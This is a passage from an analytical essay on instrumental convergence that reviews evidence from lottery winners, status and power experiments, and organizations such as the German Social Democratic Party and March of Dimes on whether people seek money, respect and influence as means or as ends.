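Cesarini and colleagues then used a model to estimate how much take-home pay a winner gives up over the rest of their life. The estimate is 17 cents per dollar won for someone who wins at 20 and 4 cents for someone who wins at 60.

These figures are lower than the American 50 cents partly because they are measured differently, so they don't show that Swedes hardly respond. Suppose a woman of 60 wins $200,000 and expects to live to 80. Ignoring interest, the prize gives her $10,000 a year, and she earns $5,000 a year less until she retires at 65. On the American measure, she earns 50 cents less for each dollar of yearly income from the prize. On the Swedish measure, she gives up $25,000 of earnings over five years, or 12.5 cents for each dollar won. The gap is wider still because the Swedish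 figure counts only take-home pay and the American figure includes both spouses' earnings.

Golosov and colleagues compared the United States and Sweden using the same measure, household earnings before tax. For each extra dollar of yearly unearned income, earnings fell by 52 cents in the United States and 33 cents in Sweden, so the Swedish drop was a little over a third smaller.

### Why most winners keep working

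Most lottery winners in both countries keep their jobs. Furaker and Hedenus (2009), in *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, surveyed Swedish winners and found that fewer than 12% had quit, about 24% had taken unpaid full-time leave, and 16% had shortened their hours. Some had done more than one of these, and 62% had done none. In a 2013 Gallup poll, two-thirds of American workers also said they would keep working if they won $10 million.

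Most prizes are too small to retire on, so continuing to work doesn't show that these people can't get enough money. Half of the American winners gained no more than about $44,000 after tax, or roughly $1,900 a year. People also work for reasons other than pay. In *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao surveyed 117 American winners whose prizes averaged $3.63 million. Those who considered work central to their lives were more likely to have kept working. This made more difference among people who had won more, since winners of small prizes had to keep working regardless.

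This survey has two weaknesses. Only 16% of the winners whom Arvey and colleagues reached returned the questionnaire, and they answered the questions about the importance of work after they had won, so some of those who quit may have decided afterwards that work had never mattered much to them. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it means that a millionaire who keeps working isn't necessarily after more money.

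### Means or appetite?

The fall in earnings shows that the average winner is not someone who wants as much money as possible and values the millionth dollar exactly as much as the first. Such a person would find the next hour of work just as worthwhile after a win as before it, and so would not cut back.

But people would cut back whether they wanted money as a means or had a taste for it that could be satisfied. To tell these apart, we need cases where people who win the same prize still have different amounts left to pay for, or where someone with an appetite for money would respond differently from someone with a plan for it. The lottery studies provide a few such cases, although neither was designed to test this.

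The Swedish lottery Triss paid some winners a lump sum and others a monthly amount for 10 to 50 years. Cesarini and colleagues found that, for prizes of equal value after adjusting for the delay in payment, both groups reduced their earnings by similar amounts. This suggests planning, because if money satisfied people as food does, money in hand should have reduced earnings more than payments due decades later. However, the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference, and someone who enjoys *being* rich might also count the future payments.

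If people want money to live on, older winners should cut back on work more than younger ones, because a $100,000 prize covers more of a 60-year-old's remaining expenses than a 30-year-old's. In the United States, older winners did cut back more. In Sweden, winners of all ages gave up similar amounts of earnings, although this was a larger share for the oldest.

For each extra dollar of yearly income from their winnings, American households in the lowest quarter of incomes earned 31 cents less and spent 73 cents more, while those in the highest quarter earned 67 cents less and spent 50 cents more. Poorer households may have had more uses left for the money, as the means explanation predicts. But richer households had larger salaries to cut, and poorer winners were more likely to stop working.

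Together, these comparisons slightly favour the means explanation. A much better test would be to ask players before the draw what they would do with the money, then see whether winners with cheap plans cut back more than winners with expensive ones.

### People who never stop

The very rich, unlike most lottery winners, have more money than they could ever spend. A fortune can keep growing after its owner has stopped seeking money, so the continued growth of many of their fortunes is weaker evidence of a limitless desire for money than it appears. If a $1 billion fortune earns 5% a year, it grows by $50 million, and its owner would have to spend or give away about $137,000 a day just to keep it from growing.

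Billionaires are subject to the same selection effect as people in high office. If most people would stop seeking money at $10 million, every self-made billionaire comes from the minority who would continue.

The economist Christopher Carroll argued in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (1998) that the richest households save more than they would if they wanted wealth only to pay for later spending, whether their own or their heirs'. He concluded that the simplest model that fits is one in which people either value wealth as an end in itself or get something from wealth they don't spend, such as power or status. Carroll could treat the two as equivalent because he was trying to explain saving. But the difference matters for instrumental convergence, because wealth is a final goal in the first case and a means in the second.

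Rich people, unlike organizations that hoard, know that they will die, so their bequests can help show why they accumulate money. If they were accumulating it for their children, they would be expected to arrange their affairs early to reduce the tax on their estates. The economist Wojciech Kopczuk examined American estate tax returns in *Bequest and Tax Planning* (2007) and found that the onset of a terminal illness lasting months or years reduced reported estates by 15 to 20%. Medical bills and lost income could not account for this, so he attributed it to tax planning that people had put off until they fell ill. He concluded that the wealthy care who gets their money, but care more about holding on to it while they are alive.

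They could have several reasons for this. Some may fear a long and expensive old age, which is a version of Hobbes's insecurity. Others may like the attention of prospective heirs, or simply like being rich. A founder whose wealth consists of shares in her own company may keep them because selling them would mean losing control. Tax returns don't show which of these motives someone has, but the founder's response to an offer of non-voting shares worth slightly more than her voting shares might. If she wanted only to be richer, she would accept the exchange. If she refused, her fortune would be partly a by-product of her wish to run the company.

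## Status: whether everyone wants respect, and why

Some of the rich may keep their fortunes for the respect that wealth brings. People without fortunes want respect too, and psychologists have more evidence for this than economists have for the wish for great wealth. There is strong evidence that people converge on wanting status, but much weaker evidence that they want it as a means to other ends.

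### The case for a universal motive

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from psychology, sociology, anthropology, economics, public health and organizational behaviour. They required four things of a fundamental motive:

1. Satisfying it affects people's long-term well-being and health, not just their mood.
2. It leads to many kinds of goal-directed behaviour.
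3. People want its object as an end, and not merely to satisfy some other motive.
4. It operates in people who differ in culture, gender, age and personality.

Many of the studies measured status by asking members of a group whom they respected and looked up to. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people whose status was one standard deviation higher were, on average, 0.45 standard deviations happier. Business students became happier after graduation if their standing among new colleagues was higher than it had been among classmates, and less happy if it was lower.

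The largest study, by Tay and Diener, included more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. In every region, people who felt respected reported greater well-being, and respect predicted positive and negative feelings better than any other need in the study. Income and education seem to matter less, since a meta-analysis of 446 samples found a correlation of only 0.08 between socioeconomic status and self-esteem. *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer* also reports that respect from others predicts self-esteem better than socioeconomic status does.

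People also react strongly when they might lose status. Dickerson and Kemeny combined 208 studies of cortisol, a hormone released under stress. Cortisol rose more than three times as much when other people might judge a participant's performance as when nobody would. People compete over even very small marks of rank. In one company, every vice president started with a one-pen desk set. One of them switched to a two-pen set, and within four days they all had three-pen sets.

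Anderson and colleagues concluded that the desire for status is universal, although not equally strong in everyone. They conceded that cross-cultural research was scant.

Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who felt they had high status had better psychological health, while people who aspired to higher status had worse. Aspiring to higher status was still linked to worse psychological health after controlling for how much status people felt they already had.

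### A shared final goal

By the third criterion, a fundamental motive is a desire for something as a final goal. If Anderson and colleagues are right that the desire for status is fundamental, we don't need instrumental convergence to explain why people with very different lives all seek respect. Similarly, nearly everyone likes sweet food, but this isn't evidence that sugar helps with most projects. A universal desire for status is good evidence for the pursuit claim, but it may show only that people share a final goal.

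The review by Anderson and colleagues does not prove that people want respect for its own sake. To test the third criterion, it considered only one other motive, the need to belong. Status still predicted well-being and self-esteem among people who felt equally accepted by others, so people probably don't want respect merely in order to be liked. They might still want it for influence, privileges or scarce resources, all of which the review lists among the rewards of status. The happiness findings don't settle the question either, since respected people get more help from others and may be happier because more of their plans succeed.

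A better test is whether people will give up money for status that gets them nothing else. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, in *Status as a Valued Resource*, tried this with 80 American students, who played in groups of four and received 30 cards each. In the first round, each player handed in as many cards as they liked, and the experimenter drew one card from the group's pile to pick a winner. In the second round, the winner had one chance at $20, with a probability equal to the share of the 30 cards they had kept. Handing in more cards therefore raised a player's chance of winning the first round but lowered their chance of getting the $20 if they won.

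For 36 of the students, the experimenters announced the winner of the first round and encouraged the others to congratulate the winner with applause. These students handed in 17.7 cards on average, compared with 16.1 among the 44 who played without applause. If everyone in a group handed in the average number, the applause lowered each player's expected winnings from about $2.32 to $2.05. The players parted afterwards, so they could not benefit from a reputation as a winner. Huberman and colleagues concluded that people value status as an end in itself.

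This evidence is direct but limited. The whole effect came from the men, who handed in an average of 19.7 cards instead of 16.7, while the women's average hardly changed. One of the four women who won the first round said she had been a bit embarrassed, so applause may not have been a reward for everyone. Both groups also overspent. Players who cared only about money, and expected the same of one another, would have handed in about 13 cards each. The students who got no applause may have enjoyed winning for its own sake or misjudged the odds. According to Anderson and colleagues, in the version of the experiment published in 2004, people in five countries gave up money for applause, but more in some countries than in others.

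Anderson and colleagues also note that power over other people brings many of the same benefits as status, yet psychologists generally find that some people want power and others avoid it. If people wanted status only for its benefits, we would expect about as many of them to want power. One explanation is that respect is a final goal for most people and power is not. Another is that power is harder to keep, because people form coalitions to depose the powerful but give respect willingly. The second explanation is compatible with instrumental convergence.

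### Dominance and prestige

People can gain rank by dominance, which means making others afraid to oppose them, or by prestige, which means having skills or knowledge that others value. When "status" means voluntary deference, it refers to prestige.

In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich trace prestige to our dependence on learning from one another. A skilled hunter can teach others without losing any of her skill, but they have to spend time with her to learn it, so they defer to her in exchange for that access. Admiration therefore draws people towards those with prestige, whereas they avoid dominant people out of fear.

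Followers can limit what a dominant person takes from them by withholding help, joining another group, or using language and projectile weapons to plan and carry out an ambush. Zeng and colleagues argue that dominance still affects who has influence and who leaves more children. Even infants of 6 to 10 months expect the larger of two rivals to get its way. By contrast, *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) found that people who harm others without also benefiting them do not reliably gain status, and it found little support for the theory that there are two routes to status.

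This disagreement is partly about what "status" means. If it means voluntary deference, threats cannot produce it, though a gang leader whom nobody respects may still use them to get what he wants.

Prestige depends on serving other people's goals. Anderson and colleagues explain that people give status to those who seem both competent at what the group needs and willing to use that competence to benefit the group. The skills that earn respect vary by group. A hunting band respects good hunters, and a design firm respects inventive designers. When asked how they win a supervisor's respect, people in the United States described displaying their awards, while people in Latin American countries were more likely to describe helping colleagues outside working hours. In laboratory games, players who gave more to a common fund earned more respect, and players gave more when others could see their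 contributions.

All this shows that people choose sensible means of getting status. It doesn't show that status is itself a means, because people also plan how to reach their final goals. To show that, we would need to know whether people seek less respect when it becomes less useful for their other goals, and the review does not report such a test.

*Be careful what you wish for* (Choi and Anderson, 2024) also found, in five preregistered studies with 1,811 participants, that people give less status to those who seem to want it. Employees had less respect for colleagues they saw as keen on status, mainly because they thought these colleagues were less willing to help others. In another study, participants who read about a hard-working, pleasant employee gave the employee less status if the motive for the hard work was a desire for status than if it was a desire for achievement. In the inequality,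 visible ambition lowers *p*, the chance that status will help someone reach a goal, because it leaves them with less status. People therefore have a reason to hide their ambition, so surveys probably understate how much status they want.

### Who could use it

Status is useful for almost any human aim because almost all aims depend on other people. A violinist needs an audience, a missionary needs listeners, and even a mathematician needs someone to read the proof. These people can refuse, and they are more willing to help someone they respect. Status is therefore useful even if most people also want respect for its own sake.

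Status is useful in a narrower range of situations than resources are, which makes it a weaker example of a convergent means. A castaway who wants to build a boat would benefit from timber, tools, strength and knowledge, but not from admiration, since nobody else is on the island. An agent that could do everything for itself would not need respect either. An agent that could force others to help would not need their respect, although it would need whatever allowed it to use force.

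An agent that depended on people who could refuse to help it would have a reason to earn their respect, even if it didn't enjoy being admired. If it sought respect for that reason alone, that would be a clear case of instrumental convergence. But if nearly all humans enjoy admiration, we can't find a clear case among them, because they may seek respect partly for the enjoyment.

Zeng and colleagues observe that prestige, which people earn by being useful to others, can turn into dominance. A respected leader attracts followers, who give the leader the means to punish disloyalty. In larger societies, prestige can also bring wealth and office, which give the leader control over other people's rewards and punishments. Someone can therefore earn respect by helping others and later use the resulting power against them.

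### How much status people want

For *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) asked 15,915 people how much they agreed with statements such as "I do things to ensure that I don't lose the status I have". On a scale from 1 to 7, the average for status was about 4.6, compared with about 5.7 each for caring for family and keeping a partner. Country averages for status ranged from 3.70 in the second American sample to 5.81 in the first Senegalese one. These were convenience samples, so the exact ranking of countries means little, but people everywhere seem to care about status without putting it first. In *The Taste for Status in International Comparison*, Davis and Wu (2019) found support for the view that differences between countries have lasting cultural foundations. If so, culture may partly explain how much status people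 want, even if it doesn't explain why they want it at all.

People also care how much status others have. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) told 226 students that their group had rated their status as 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the other members had received 4 or 6 on average. Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everyone had a 4. Those with a 6 felt better if the others had only a 4, although this difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The students believed that the ratings would decide who led a later exercise, so some may have felt better because they expected to lead.

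Anderson and Hildreth then asked 715 people online to choose between imaginary groups. Let *x* be a person's own status and *y* the average status of everyone else. If the person values *x*/*y*^γ, then γ measures how much relative standing matters. At γ = 0 only the person's own level counts, and at γ = 1 only the ratio counts. A person with γ = 0.5 would be indifferent between a status of 5 where others average 6 and a status of 4.08 where others average 4, because

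γ = ln(5/4.08) / ln(6/4) ≈ 0.50.

When offered this choice, 53% took the lower status in the lower-ranked group. Over seven such choices, the average γ was 0.52.

Such preferences fit either explanation. Someone who enjoys being admired more than others will want to outrank them, and so will someone who needs respect to win a promotion that only one person can have. In both cases it is hard to see how a whole group could be satisfied, because not everyone can stand above the average. Status may not satisfy individuals for long either. Anderson and colleagues describe experiments in which people cared more about respect after learning that others thought highly of them, and would pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it. This resembles Hobbes's account of power, in which people need more to keep what they have.

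Still, not everyone wants to be at the top. Anderson and colleagues report that 88% of participants in one study wanted the first or second rank in a laboratory group, but only 55% in another wanted to be at or near the top of their real groups, such as workplaces and sports teams. A quarter of Anderson and Hildreth's respondents chose an imaginary group whose other members ranked above them, even though they could have outranked the others without giving anything up. Perhaps they saw an advantage in belonging to a group of highly respected people.

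According to Anderson and colleagues, people chose a lower rank when they believed the group expected it of them, and so did not really prefer it. They might have been avoiding criticism and rejection, which *Is Deference the Price of Being Reasonable?* describes as risks for people who refuse to defer when others expect little of them. Someone who accepts a low rank to avoid those risks may want respect as much as anyone. But other people may get all the respect they want from a middling rank. If the group offered a higher rank, the first kind of person would accept it, while the second would have no reason to.

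## Power: who wants it, as a means or as an end

A person can have plenty of respect but little power. A retired judge, for example, may still be widely respected but no longer decides cases. Most research on who wants power studies only one part of it, influence over what happens to others. Some people may want this influence as a means to something else, and others may simply enjoy having it.

### What people say they value

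Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared the values of people in 63 nations. Participants rated dozens of values as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, school teachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. Of the ten types of value, power came last in all three sets of samples. These are the average ratings for five of the types:

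| Type of value | Some of the items | 13 nations | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | helpful, honest, loyal | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | freedom, choosing own goals | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Achievement | successful, ambitious, influential | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Tradition | humble, devout | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | social power, authority, wealth | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

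Nations might agree because they copied their values from one another, which is Galton's problem again. If they had copied their neighbours, each nation's ratings should resemble its region's more than the world's. Schwartz and Bardi found this in Africa, where students' ratings had an average correlation of 0.94 with the region's and 0.73 with the world's. In the other regions they checked, the difference averaged only 0.01. Recent borrowing between neighbours is therefore an unlikely explanation, but older or more distant influences remain possible.

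The low rating for power is less informative than it looks, partly because of how the survey divides values. Its "power" category combines influence over people with wealth and public image, while freedom and choosing one's own goals count as self-direction, which came second or third. Someone who badly wants to be able to carry out her own plans could therefore rate power near the bottom and self-direction near the top.

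People may also understate their wish for power, because others respect them less if they seem ambitious. Schwartz and Bardi reply that, in Finland and Israel, people who tended to present themselves favourably did not rate the values any differently, and that people's ratings predict what they do, including how they vote and which occupations they choose. These correlations are good evidence that individuals really do differ. But they would be the same if everyone took a point off their rating for power, and the average rating would then be too low. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that power ranks low because societies discourage people from valuing it, since its pursuit often harms others. People brought up to disapprove of wanting power might well be reluctant to admit that they want it, which makes this kind of understatement rather plausible.

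A more basic limit is that respondents rated values as guiding principles. People who want power only as a means may not see it as one, just as a delivery driver who buys fuel every day would hardly call fuel a guiding principle. Nearly everyone in a market society seeks some money, even though wealth is one of the items in the lowest-rated type. We would expect this if people want money as a means, although we might also expect it if money were an appetite they are not proud of. The survey suggests that few people regard power as one of their main final goals, but it provides very little evidence about how many want it for other reasons.

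### Paying for power that achieves nothing

In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) based an experiment on Bertrand Russell's distinction between power as a means and power as an end. They recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Portugal, Poland and Mexico. They defined power solely as influence over other people's outcomes.

In the first step, each participant chose between two ways of paying two strangers. Option A gave each stranger 2,000 points. Option B gave one of them 3,000 points and the other an amount that changed from round to round. The participant's own pay did not depend on the choice. After ten rounds, the researchers could estimate the amount at which the participant would be equally happy with either option.

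Suppose a participant picks option B whenever the second stranger gets more than 1,400 points, and option A whenever he gets less. She is then indifferent between 2,000 points each and a split of 3,000 and 1,400. The unequal split gives the strangers 400 more points in total but creates a gap of 1,600 points between them, so she behaves as if each point of inequality cancels a quarter of a point from the total.

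In the second step, the participant saw her two equally good options again, with two new strangers. She could choose between the options herself or leave the choice to another participant, called the delegate. Making the choice herself had a price, which varied over ten rounds from 500 points to −500. She paid positive prices out of an endowment of 2,000 points, and a negative price meant she received a bonus for choosing. Since she did not mind which option the strangers got, she had no reason to care who chose it unless she liked or disliked the act of choosing. She made the decision in private, so she could not gain prestige from it.

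Gomez-Martinez and Herz could identify a point of indifference for 1,514 of the participants. Of these, 41.4% would pay to choose, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% would pay to *avoid* choosing. Those who wanted to choose would give up an average of 163.5 points, or 8.2% of their endowment. Those who wanted to avoid it would give up 93.9 points, or 4.7%. The average over everyone is therefore

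0.414 × 8.2% + 0.398 × 0% − 0.188 × 4.7% ≈ 2.5%,

or about 50 points. At the experiment's exchange rate, 50 points were worth about 4 pence.

An error in the first step could inflate this figure, because a participant who still slightly preferred one option would have an ordinary reason to pay for the choice. But the average fell only to 43.9 points among the 1,005 people whose first-step choices were perfectly consistent. Habit is harder to rule out as an explanation. People usually do better outside the laboratory if they make their own decisions, and some participants may have followed that rule without noticing that it gained them nothing here. If so, their willingness to pay should fade with practice.

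The experiment shows that many people have an intrinsic preference for influence, but not how much of the ordinary pursuit of power this preference explains. Gomez-Martinez and Herz say that their design cannot compare the strength of intrinsic and instrumental motives. They describe the 39.8% as having purely instrumental preferences, but the experiment never offered these people influence that was useful to them, and some of them might not have paid even for useful influence.

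The same method could measure the instrumental motive if the researchers added a round in which the participant strongly preferred one option and the delegate might pick the other. If she would pay 50 points to choose between options she likes equally, and 200 points when one is clearly worse, the extra 150 points would measure what the influence was worth to her as a means. The 3-to-1 ratio of its value as a means to its value as an end would apply only to that choice.

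*The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) also found an intrinsic preference for influence in a laboratory experiment. Two players began with $12.30 each, and one of them could spend up to $2 on the ability to change the other's earnings. At a rate of $4 per dollar in either direction, for example, 50 cents would let her set her partner's earnings anywhere between $10.30 and $14.30. Giving her partner just one extra dollar would cost her only 25 cents.

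Participants often bought more influence than they used. Many spent just as much in another version of the game, where they could change only their partner's "points", which were worth nothing. Telling participants for certain that they were in control, or telling their partners, did not change how much participants spent, so they do not seem to have wanted recognition. Gidseg concludes that they liked having options.

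People who enjoy influence do not necessarily want to dominate others. Of the participants who bought influence more than once, some never lowered their partner's earnings (28% of all participants), some never raised them (10%), and some both raised and lowered them (37%). The other 24% bought influence at most once.

Gidseg found hardly anyone who disliked influence, whereas almost a fifth of Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants would pay to avoid it. The experiments' designs may explain the difference. In Gidseg's game, a player who bought nothing left her partner with $12.30, and nobody had to decide anything. In the other experiment, someone had to choose between two strangers' interests, and a person who found this unpleasant could pay to pass the choice to someone else. Both experiments involved very small sums and gave participants little else to do, so some may have paid a few cents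 just to make the session more interesting.

As with status, some people seek influence partly as a final goal. But this desire seems much less widespread than the desire for respect. It also seems stronger in some countries than in others, since the average Mexican participant would pay more than three times as much for it as the average American.

### Influence or independence

Powerful positions offer both influence over others and autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. A restaurant owner can tell the cooks what to do, and she can also close for August without asking anyone. The experiments on paying for influence deliberately excluded autonomy by giving participants no say over their own pay apart from what they spent.

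In 2016 the social psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues reported nine studies, with participants from Europe, the United States and India, on whether people want power for autonomy or for influence over others. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, while experiencing it as influence made no difference. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also satisfied the desire for power. The results held whether the researchers measured or manipulated people's experiences of power.

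Experiments suggest that people will accept choice in place of power, and power in place of choice. *Power and Choice* proposes that both serve a need for personal control, so lacking one should make people want the other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, participants who imagined being an employee rather than a boss were willing to drive farther or wait longer to reach a shop with fifteen kinds of ice cream or eyeglasses instead of three. Other participants, who had been deprived of choice, expressed a stronger desire for a high-power position. People who had plenty of either were fairly content without the other.

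This matters for instrumental convergence because a wish to be left alone has a natural stopping point. A tenant who wants to be free of her landlord has what she wanted once she owns a small house, and a second house would not make her any freer. In the inequality (*p* − *q*) × *v* > *c*, her chance of success without further power, *q*, is already close to 1, so more power can add almost nothing. Someone who wants influence to convert the whole world has no such reason to stop until everyone has converted.

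How soon a person stops seeking power depends on other people. Even someone who wants only to be left alone has Hobbes's reason to keep seeking power if his neighbours won't leave him alone. Having a stopping point also doesn't guarantee that anyone else is safe, as Stuart Russell's coffee robot shows.

Beyond a certain level, influence may also be a poor means to autonomy. In *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, Leach, Weick and Lammers combined data from 298 new participants and 498 participants in earlier studies, including two of the nine. Participants recalled a time when they had control over others, had none, were free of others' control or were subject to it. They then rated how much influence and autonomy they had at the time.

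Leach and colleagues expected people with a lot of influence to also feel autonomous. People who recalled controlling others did report much more autonomy than those who recalled being under someone's control, by 1.41 standard deviations, but no more, within the margin of error, than those who recalled having no control over anyone. A follow-up survey of 266 students found the same pattern, and the link between influence and autonomy was stronger among people who had little of either.

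If this is right, becoming a supervisor helps someone whose boss watches her closely, but does much less for someone who already works as she pleases. A supervisor also has to answer for the people under her. The evidence comes from memories, however, and people who recall giving orders may be recalling different kinds of job from those who recall being free. Results in this literature have also not always replicated. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated a 2009 experiment by Lammers and others on how the two kinds of power affect behaviour, with 295 participants instead of 113, and reproduced only some of the results.

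An earlier survey by Lammers and others suggests the same thing outside the laboratory. According to Univers' *Power is not addictive*, about a thousand highly educated readers of the Dutch magazine *Intermediair* answered questions about their desire for power. That desire was no stronger among middle managers than among people who managed nobody, and it was weaker among those at the top. The researchers' explanation is that senior people have the freedom they wanted. This doesn't fit the idea that ambition grows with success, although it may fit Hobbes, since a Dutch executive has little reason to fear losing everything. People at the top may also have said they wanted less power because there was little more for them to get.

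If people want influence mainly for the sake of autonomy, then influence is a means, but autonomy could be either a means or an end. Autonomy is useful for nearly any project, because other people can interfere with nearly any project. But Gidseg cites earlier experiments in which people valued control over their own outcomes even when it did not raise their earnings, and self-direction ranks near the top of people's guiding principles. So autonomy is probably an end for many people as well as a means. If people wanted power entirely because they valued autonomy as an end, they would be choosing the same means because they share an end.

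To find a clearer case of convergence, researchers would have to vary how much autonomy helps people achieve their other goals. If people want autonomy as a means, a novelist who needs long uninterrupted mornings should give up more pay to control her schedule than a colleague who does nothing in particular with his free time. If both would give up the same amount, they probably value autonomy itself.

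### Who wants to be in charge

Surveys of workers find that most do not want to manage anyone. In an Ipsos Karian and Box survey of 5,000 British employees, only 15% of those who were not managers found the role appealing, according to CXM's *The Role Nobody Wants*. In the United States, 30% of employees who managed no one told a LinkedIn survey that they wanted to become people managers, according to Gaulin's *Fewer Employees Want to Step into Management Roles, Survey Finds*. Different wording may explain much of the gap, since a person can want a promotion without finding the work attractive.

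CXM presents this as the end of an era in which management was the dominant ambition, but older figures are similar. In a CareerBuilder survey of 3,625 American workers, 34% aspired to leadership positions and only 7% to senior management (Human Resources Online, *Your staff don't want to get promoted*). The survey is from 2014 (Business Insider, *Most Americans don't want to be the boss*).

Someone who turns down a management job may still want power. The job comes with long hours and other people's problems, which raise *c*, and the rewards may be falling. Gallup (2026) found that the share of managers worldwide who felt engaged in their work fell from 27% to 22% in 2025. In another survey that Business Insider cites, only a third of nearly 1,500 American workers thought that becoming a manager could advance their careers.

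Middle managers have influence without much autonomy, because they take orders as well as give them. If people mainly want autonomy, the job should be unpopular, and among young workers it is. Fortune (2025) reports that the recruitment company Robert Walters surveyed 2,000 white-collar workers, and 52% of the 800 from Generation Z said they would rather not be middle managers. Fortune attributes this partly to a wish for independence, but also to layoffs and stagnant salaries.

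Even fewer people want political office. Verasight surveyed 494 Americans in July 2025 for *Seven in ten say they're unlikely to ever run for office*, and 70% said they were unlikely ever to run. Another 14% did not rule it out but had no current interest, 13% might run if the opportunity arose, and 3% definitely wanted to. The 3% is only about 15 people, so it is a very rough estimate.

Many more people think about running for office than intend to do it. Change Research's *The Gender Gap in Political Ambition Persists in 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,006 American voters, found that 36% of men and 20% of women had thought about running.

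A person who cares a great deal about politics can have good reasons not to run for office. Suppose a school reform is worth 1,000 units to a teacher, she has a 2% chance of winning a seat, and holding the seat would raise the chance of the reform by 10 percentage points. Running is then worth 0.02 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 2 units to her, so it would be a mistake if the burden of campaigning were 20 units. If someone offered her the seat without a campaign, it would be worth 100 units, and she might well accept. These numbers are invented, but they show why a survey about running for office is weak evidence of how many people would *like* to have its power.

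Men consider running for office more often than women do, and this difference gives a small hint about which motive matters more. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found no gender difference in intrinsic preferences for influence. If their measure carries over to politics, enjoying influence more is not why men consider running more often. They may expect better odds, or expect to give up less by running. Change Research found an even wider "qualification gap" between men and women, and someone who doubts that she is qualified will put *p* lower, whatever she hopes to achieve.

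People who reach positions of authority differ from those who don't, although it is hard to say why. Cisłak, Wójcik and Białobrzeska (2022), in *Social Position and Personal Versus Social Focus*, analysed survey data from 48,105 people in 29 countries. Managers gave more weight than non-managers to self-enhancement, which combines the power and achievement values from Schwartz's list. This could be the selection effect that Bertrand Russell expected. But Cisłak and colleagues favour the explanation that becoming a manager makes people see themselves as ranking higher in society, which encourages them to put their own goals first.

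Wanting power doesn't reliably lead to getting it. *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (2023) suggests that cynical people, who tend to feel that they have little control over their lives, may want power so that they can be independent of others. If cynical people want power more but their colleagues are reluctant to give it to them, some of the people who want power most could be less likely to get it. A study could test this by measuring people's desire for power when they start their careers and again after some of them have been promoted.

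## Firms, charities, religious orders and public agencies

Organizations' stated purposes vary more than people's private ambitions do. A charity may aim to end polio, and pursue that more single-mindedly than most people pursue anything. A socialist party may aim to abolish capitalism, an abbey to worship God and an oil company to enrich its shareholders.

If instrumental convergence holds for organizations, they should all seek money, staff and influence while these serve their stated purpose, and stop when these no longer do. The best-known cases fit only the first part of this prediction, because the organizations carried on, and often grew, when their resources no longer served that purpose.

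### A party and a charity that outlived their aims

The German Social Democratic Party was the largest and richest socialist party in the world when the sociologist Robert Michels, a former member, published his study of it in 1911. His argument, extracted in English translation as *Oligarchy*, starts from the usefulness of organization. A single worker is defenceless against an employer, so workers have to combine to get anything from employers. But ten thousand members cannot meet to settle everyday business, so they elect delegates. As the work becomes too specialized for amateurs, the delegates turn into salaried officials whom the members can hardly supervise or replace.

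These officials then have a reason of their own to keep the party going. Of the 141 students Michels counted at the party's school in Berlin, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. He noted that people who failed to get such a job were apt to be discontented with the party. Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* reports that Michels concluded the party stops being a means and "gradually becomes an end-in-itself". He later used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, even though their principles required them to. Opposition would have put the parties themselves at risk.

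Michels is famous for the "iron law of oligarchy", the claim that a few leaders come to rule every organization. But a party ruled by a few leaders could still work single-mindedly for revolution. His claim that survival displaced the party's aims is the one that matters for instrumental convergence, and the evidence for it is weaker. Michels's teacher Max Weber objected in 1910 that power need not make an organization conservative, since the Jacobins had used theirs for revolution. Drochon adds that ordinary members seem to have preferred better living conditions to revolution, in which case the leaders who quietly dropped it were doing what the members wanted. *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (Jacobin, 2024) accepts that officials tend to dominate large parties but finds serious flaws in the supposed law.

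Even if Michels was right, the party is an odd example of instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of convergent values includes both self-preservation and keeping one's final goals intact. On Michels's account, the party preserved itself by giving up its goal of revolution, which no agent that cared only about revolution would have chosen to do.

The American polio charity achieved its original goal and then took up new ones. Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938 "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio, according to *Marching to a Different Mission* in Stanford Social Innovation Review. The foundation raised money through a yearly appeal, the March of Dimes, and paid for much of the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine, which came into general use in 1955. The sociologist David Sills studied its volunteers for his book *The Volunteers*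 (1957), which raised the question of what becomes of volunteers' devotion once they have done the job, according to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*. *March of Dimes begins* (Vigue, 2022) reports that the foundation turned to birth defects, premature births and infant mortality in 1958. Now called March of Dimes, it describes its aim as healthy mothers and babies.

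Supporters had reasonable arguments for keeping the organization going, though critics can easily portray it as looking for an excuse to exist. Eleanor Roosevelt wrote in a newspaper column (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1960) that the polio work had to continue because some people had missed their three shots and earlier patients would need care for a long time. A fundraising appeal (Utah Digital Newspapers) presented the vaccine as proof that the organization would also find a way to prevent birth defects and arthritis. Local branches, trained volunteers and a trusted name take years to build and are about as useful against one childhood disease as against another, so someone who cared about sick children in general would have been foolish to give them up.

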